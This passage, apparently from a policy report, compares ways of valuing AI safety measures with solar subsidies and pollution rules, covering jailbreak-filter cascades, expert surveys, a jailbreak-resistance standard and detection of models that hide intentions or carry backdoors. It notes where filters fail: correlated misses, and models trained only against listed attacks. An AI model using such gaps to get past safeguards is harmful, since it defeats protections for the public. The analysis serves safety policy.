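| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Attacks stopped by the pair | Attacks added by the second filter | Cost of each added attack |
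|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 990 | 90 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | $1,800 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 900 | 0 | No benefit at any price |

Suppose two filters cost $90,000 each, and each would stop 900 of 1,000 attacks if used alone. An abatement curve would show both at $100 per attack stopped, and adding their widths would give an impossible total of 1,800 attacks stopped. Even if the filters make mistakes independently, the second stops only 90 of the 100 attacks that the first misses, so it costs $1,000 per additional attack stopped, ten times as much as the first. If the filters refuse different harmless requests, the second also adds nearly as many mistaken refusals as the first, for a much smaller benefit.

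The way engineers connect the filters matters as much as how good each one is. A cascade blocks an attack only if both filters catch it, so two filters that each catch 90% of attacks will together stop 81% if their mistakes are independent and 90% if their mistakes are identical. The first stage therefore has to flag almost anything suspicious.

Developers can measure this overlap by running both filters on the same stored attacks, as Anthropic did with its probe and its classifier, though new attacks could change the result.

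### Ranking without a single score

Taylor's method of sorting measures into groups needs no common unit, so researchers can use it on AI safeguards now. Anthropic's four weapons filters, for example, have figures for computing, vulnerabilities and refusals. The plain cascade beats both earlier systems on all three. The cascade with a probe does better than the plain one on the first two but worse on refusals, so both belong in the top group. The smallest differences in vulnerabilities are best treated as ties.

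This method works for comparing versions of the same filter, but it would do little to compare a filter with interpretability research, because each is likely to be better than the other at something. Adding more kinds of risk makes it even more common that neither measure ranks above the other.

### What experts rank highest

Another way to estimate the benefit of each measure is to ask experts. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey listed 50 statements about what the companies should do, and on average the respondents agreed with every one. Five practices each had 98% support: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, limits on how people can use a model, and red-teaming. Because support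 for these five was equally strong, the survey gives a company with a limited budget little help in choosing between them.

A 2024 survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to a ranking. In it, 76 experts assessed 27 measures, including their effectiveness against four kinds of risk and their technical feasibility. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Each had over 60% agreement among experts for every kind of risk, and over 40% of experts included it in their preferred combination of measures.

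All three mainly produce information, so their benefit depends on what companies and governments do with it. The experts may have assumed that someone would act on a bad audit. Technical feasibility also differs from cost, since a feasible audit can still delay a launch by two months.

When it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that making a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 comply with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. These figures cover a whole package of duties, so readers can't tell from them which duty is the best value, and they were for ordinary high-risk products rather than today's largest models.

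In a future survey, researchers could ask the same experts to fill in both columns and to estimate how much each measure would add for a developer that already has certain others in place. The 27 measures make about 134 million combinations but only 351 pairs, and experts would need to consider only the pairs whose measures seem likely to overlap or depend on each other.

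## Policy with and without a unit cost

Governments must decide which AI safety measures to fund or require before experts have ranked them all. Officials could use price to guide solar policy, but for AI safety they may have to borrow methods from fields where policymakers had no such measure.

### SunShot's price target

The US government launched its SunShot programme in February 2011 to make solar power competitive without subsidies by 2020. For large plants, that meant cutting costs by 75%, to about $1 per watt or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The SunShot Initiative*.

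Because the target was a price, officials could measure and report progress toward it. If the price starts at 28 cents and the target is 6 cents, a price of 17 cents is halfway. After three years, the U.S. Department of Energy said large plants were more than 60% of the way to the target. In September 2017 it announced that they had reached it, three years early. By then, electricity from home systems had fallen from 52 cents to 16 cents, according to the department's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*.

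The U.S. Department of Energy then changed what it funded. Its *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) announced up to $62 million for plants that store the sun's heat and $20 million for electronics that help the grid handle solar power. Research on cutting costs continued, with new targets. The latest targets, in *Solar Energy Technologies Office Updated 2030 Goals for Utility-Scale Photovoltaics*, are 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2025 and 2 cents for 2030.

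Reaching the target didn't prove that SunShot caused the fall in price. The department itself gave most of the credit to cheap panels, which American developers bought on a world market. If foreign factories had cut their prices enough, SunShot could have achieved nothing and still met its goal. The price was a better test of failure, because nobody could have called the programme a success if the price had stayed at 28 cents.

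With a unit cost, a research office can see when it is behind its target. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average cost of electricity from new large plants, before tax credits, rose from $53 per megawatt-hour in 2023 to $60 in 2024. That is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the 2025 target of 3 cents. The target is for a site with average sunshine, while the $60 is an average of real projects, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Higher financing costs were one of the causes, and a research office can do little about interest rates.

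### Germany's feed-in tariff

Germany paid for solar electricity instead of setting a target for its cost. From 2000, anyone who installed panels could sell the electricity at a guaranteed price, called a feed-in tariff, for 20 years. Consumers covered the extra cost through their bills. The tariff started at 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rate for new systems fell by 5% a year. A policymaker interviewed for *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann 2014) said they had chosen 5% by looking at the usual learning rates of comparable industries.

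Panels got cheaper faster than that, and investors made large profits. In 2009 the government tied the size of the tariff cuts to demand. The tariff for new systems would fall by 8 to 10% in 2010. The cut would be one percentage point larger if Germans installed more than 1,500 megawatts in a year, and one point smaller if they installed less than 1,000.

The rule failed almost immediately. The price of a complete solar system fell 29% during 2009, because manufacturers had built too many factories, Asian panels were cheap and silicon prices had dropped. The rule allowed a tariff cut of at most 11%. If the tariff had just covered the cost of a system at the start of that year, the largest cut would have left it at 89% of its old level by the end, when a system cost 71% as much. A new investor would then have received 25% more than the system cost.

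Germans installed 3,800 megawatts in 2009, but the rule treated all totals above 1,500 the same. Parliament added one-off cuts of 10% and 3% in 2010, but installations still rose to about 7,400 megawatts that year and 7,500 the next, both more than twice the top of the government's target range.

Mistakes in setting the tariff were expensive because each system kept its tariff for 20 years. At a typical German output of 950 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, paying one cent too much per kilowatt-hour to everyone who installed panels in 2010 would cost about €70 million a year, or €1.4 billion in total. *Solar Energy Support in Germany* (Weiss 2014), a report for the US solar industry's trade association, shows yearly payments to solar owners rising from under €2 billion in 2007 to nearly €10 billion in 2013. Weiss still considered the programme fairly successful because it helped make solar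 cheap, but thought the tariff should have fallen faster.

The rule for adjusting the tariff used only the number of megawatts installed. Officials could tell that the rule was too slow because they could compare the tariff with the price of a system.

Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri and colleagues (2020), in *Can designs inspired by control theory keep deployment policies effective and cost-efficient*, simulated better rules, using a method that engineers use to keep machines at a steady speed or temperature. Each month, the rule changes the tariff:

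new tariff = old tariff + a × (last month's miss) + b × (total miss so far) + c × (change in the miss)

The miss is how far installations are above or below the target, and a, b and c are small negative numbers. With the study's values, if installations were 100 megawatts above target last month and are 500 above target overall, the tariff falls by 0.4 cents for the first miss and 0.1 for the second. The third term makes almost no difference. The rule works without a forecast of how fast panels will get cheaper.

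The best version tracked the cost of the policy instead of installations, and it cost about 12% less per gigawatt than a simulation of Germany's actual policy. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose a, b and c using the same years on which they tested the rule, and their simulated investors couldn't rush to buy before an expected cut. Germany later adopted more responsive automatic cuts, which prevented further surges, but it then installed too little to meet its targets.

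Deciding when to stop paying has also been hard. An earlier reform would have ended support once Germany had 52 gigawatts of solar power, but parliament removed that limit in 2020, shortly before installations reached it. In July 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, proposed phasing out the tariff for small rooftop systems because they are now profitable without it. The governing parties have since made a tentative deal to keep the tariff for systems up to 25 kilowatts, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026).

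In Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany's renewables* (2026), the solar lobby cites an estimate that a typical new home system needs only 0.8 cents of support per kilowatt-hour. The main industry federation wants the cuts in order to lower the cost of the whole electricity system. The price has greatly narrowed the disagreement but has not ended it.

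### Requiring what the leaders already do

US pollution law often works without a target price. Several of its standards, with names such as "best available technology", require every company to match what the cleanest ones have achieved. Under the rule for toxic air pollutants that Congress passed in 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averages the emissions of the cleanest 12% of plants in any industry with at least 30. Existing plants may not emit more than that average. The agency can set a stricter limit after considering the cost, but not a looser one. New plants have to match the best similar plant.

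Suppose an industry has 50 plants and the cleanest six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product. The average is 4, so that becomes the limit for all 50 plants, and even two of the cleanest six have to cut their emissions. The EPA has to measure emissions, but it doesn't have to calculate how much harm a kilogram does or what it costs to prevent one. If several companies already meet the limit and stay in business, meeting it is probably affordable.

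Critics usually complain that such rules stop technology from improving. In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that the rules get existing equipment installed but give companies little reason to develop anything better. Although a company may normally use any method that meets the numerical limit, the safest choice is the equipment regulators had in mind when they set it, since an untested method might fail. If a company does invent something better, regulators may later require the company to install it at all of its plants.

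Equipment suppliers have the opposite incentive, because a stricter rule brings them customers. The history of scrubbers supports both views, since scrubbers got cheaper under such rules while invention in coal cleaning dwindled.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its test results in July 2026, applies similar logic to AI. It requires safeguards good enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a set of common jailbreak techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass killing. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer can meet the standard, because several already use the necessary defences in their products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for selling AI to public bodies.

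The cost argument is weaker for AI than for pollution. Running a filter may take about 1% of a large company's computing, but a small company would have to spread the development cost over far fewer customers. Users can also switch off the filters on open-weight models, so a law based on the standard might effectively ban publishing the most capable of these models.

The standard specifies which attacks a model must resist and leaves the choice of defence to the developer, which should reduce the risk of locking developers into current defences. But a developer could train its model against the listed attacks and leave it vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to update the list, but it would have to do so quickly. The eight years that US law gives the EPA between reviews of its toxic air standards would be too long, since eight years ago OpenAI had only just published its first GPT model.

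A rule based on the leaders' practice also can't show whether the leaders are safe enough. Congress anticipated this problem when it regulated toxic air pollutants. It told the EPA to estimate, within eight years of setting a standard, the risk that remained after plants had met it, and to tighten the limit if that risk was still too high. A similar review for AI would need an estimate of the remaining risk, which nobody can yet make with much confidence.

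### Targets for spending and computing

Another substitute is a target for effort. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* then reported, based on unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

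Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it didn't publish how much computing the team used. The promised 20% applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing grew tenfold by the end of the four years, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They pointed out that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

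A budget share is easy to calculate once everyone agrees on what counts as safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million of its $900 million research budget on preventing misuse and $200 million on training its models to follow people's preferences. The safety share is a third if both count, but 11% if preference training counts as product development.

Spending targets can also penalise efficiency. Anthropic cut the computing needed for its weapons filters by 96.5%. Under a rule that counted computing spent on safeguards, it would have seemed to care less about safety. The problem is smaller for research, where money saved on one project can go to another. A target with published accounts would at least show whether a company had kept its promise.

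### Duties to report, test and wait

American states have mostly required procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

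Officials can easily tell whether companies are complying, for example by checking whether a report arrived within 72 hours. But a company could meet every deadline while its models became more dangerous. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but would need a separate standard to judge whether the framework was good.

These laws might eventually help with measurement, since a legal duty to report also covers incidents that never reach the news. The counts would be much more useful if the states agreed on what an incident is and companies also reported how much people had used each model.

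In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

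A waiting period is a firm limit that doesn't require a unit of safety, because it is measured in days. Knowing how many days are enough is much harder. A 60-day wait is more than enough if testers can find a model's worst flaws in a month, but even 90 days is too short if the flaws appear only after a year of use.

### The case for relying on limits

One possible conclusion is that governments should rely less on funding safety research and more on limits. If SunShot had failed, people would have seen it in the price of solar power within a few years. A safety research programme could spend money for a decade, publish hundreds of papers and leave the risk unchanged, and nobody would have a measurement that revealed the failure. Meanwhile, companies would keep releasing stronger models, assuming the research was working.

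In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared fixed limits with financial incentives when a regulator is unsure what it will cost companies to comply. A limit works better if harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a small miscalculation could be disastrous. An incentive works better if harm rises gently but the cost of complying rises steeply. People who think a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control believe the harm would rise very steeply, which would favor a limit.

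The regulator in Weitzman's model could measure the thing that caused the harm, but supporters of limits on AI would need to show that whatever they restrict, such as the computing used for training, is closely related to danger. A limit on computing could miss a small model that learned dangerous skills from better data. Supporters would also need to show that the limit reduces total risk and doesn't just move the work to a company or country without one.

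The hardest thing to specify is when to lift a limit. A government that blocks a training run has to say what evidence would change its mind, and that evidence would be a measurement of safety, which research funders lack too. Limits therefore face the same measurement problem, but they change what happens if nobody solves it. The model stays unbuilt and the public loses whatever good it would have done, whereas without a limit the company releases the model and the public bears the risk.

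### The case for funding innovation anyway

The opposing view is that innovation policy has often worked before anyone had a good cost measure. The US government effectively required scrubbers on new coal plants in 1979, but Rubin and colleagues didn't publish their cost curve for scrubbers until 2004. Light had been getting cheaper for nearly two centuries before Nordhaus calculated by how much. If governments had waited for these measurements, they would have missed most of the progress.

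These examples support a narrower claim than they seem to, because people could measure performance from the start, even though the cost curves came late. Engineers could test how much sulphur a scrubber removed, and anyone could see that a kerosene lamp was brighter than a candle. To extend the argument to AI safety as a whole, its supporters would need an example of successful innovation policy in a field where nobody could tell whether the product worked.

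The case for a target is stronger for jailbreak filters, because developers can already partly measure how well they perform. A government could set a target like SunShot's. For example, by 2029 a filter would have to add no more than 1% to a model's computing, refuse no more than 0.05% of harmless requests, and withstand 2,000 hours of attacks by independent experts. Officials could announce when a filter had met all three conditions, then move the money to another problem. The experts would have to be at least as skilled as this year's and free to use new attacks, or the target would get easier over time.

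Supporters would still need to show that these partial measures correspond to real protection. It would be good evidence if developers with better scores had fewer confirmed cases of serious misuse for the same amount of use. Supporters would also need to show that the funding caused the improvement. A funder could test this by comparing research teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one, to see whose filters had improved more two years later.

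Nobody could yet write a comparable target for detecting a model that hides its intentions. A method that finds planted backdoors like Canale's might still miss hidden behaviour that a model developed on its own. Governments have good reason to fund this research, but they might not find out for years that it had failed. The argument for limits is considerably stronger here than it is for filters.
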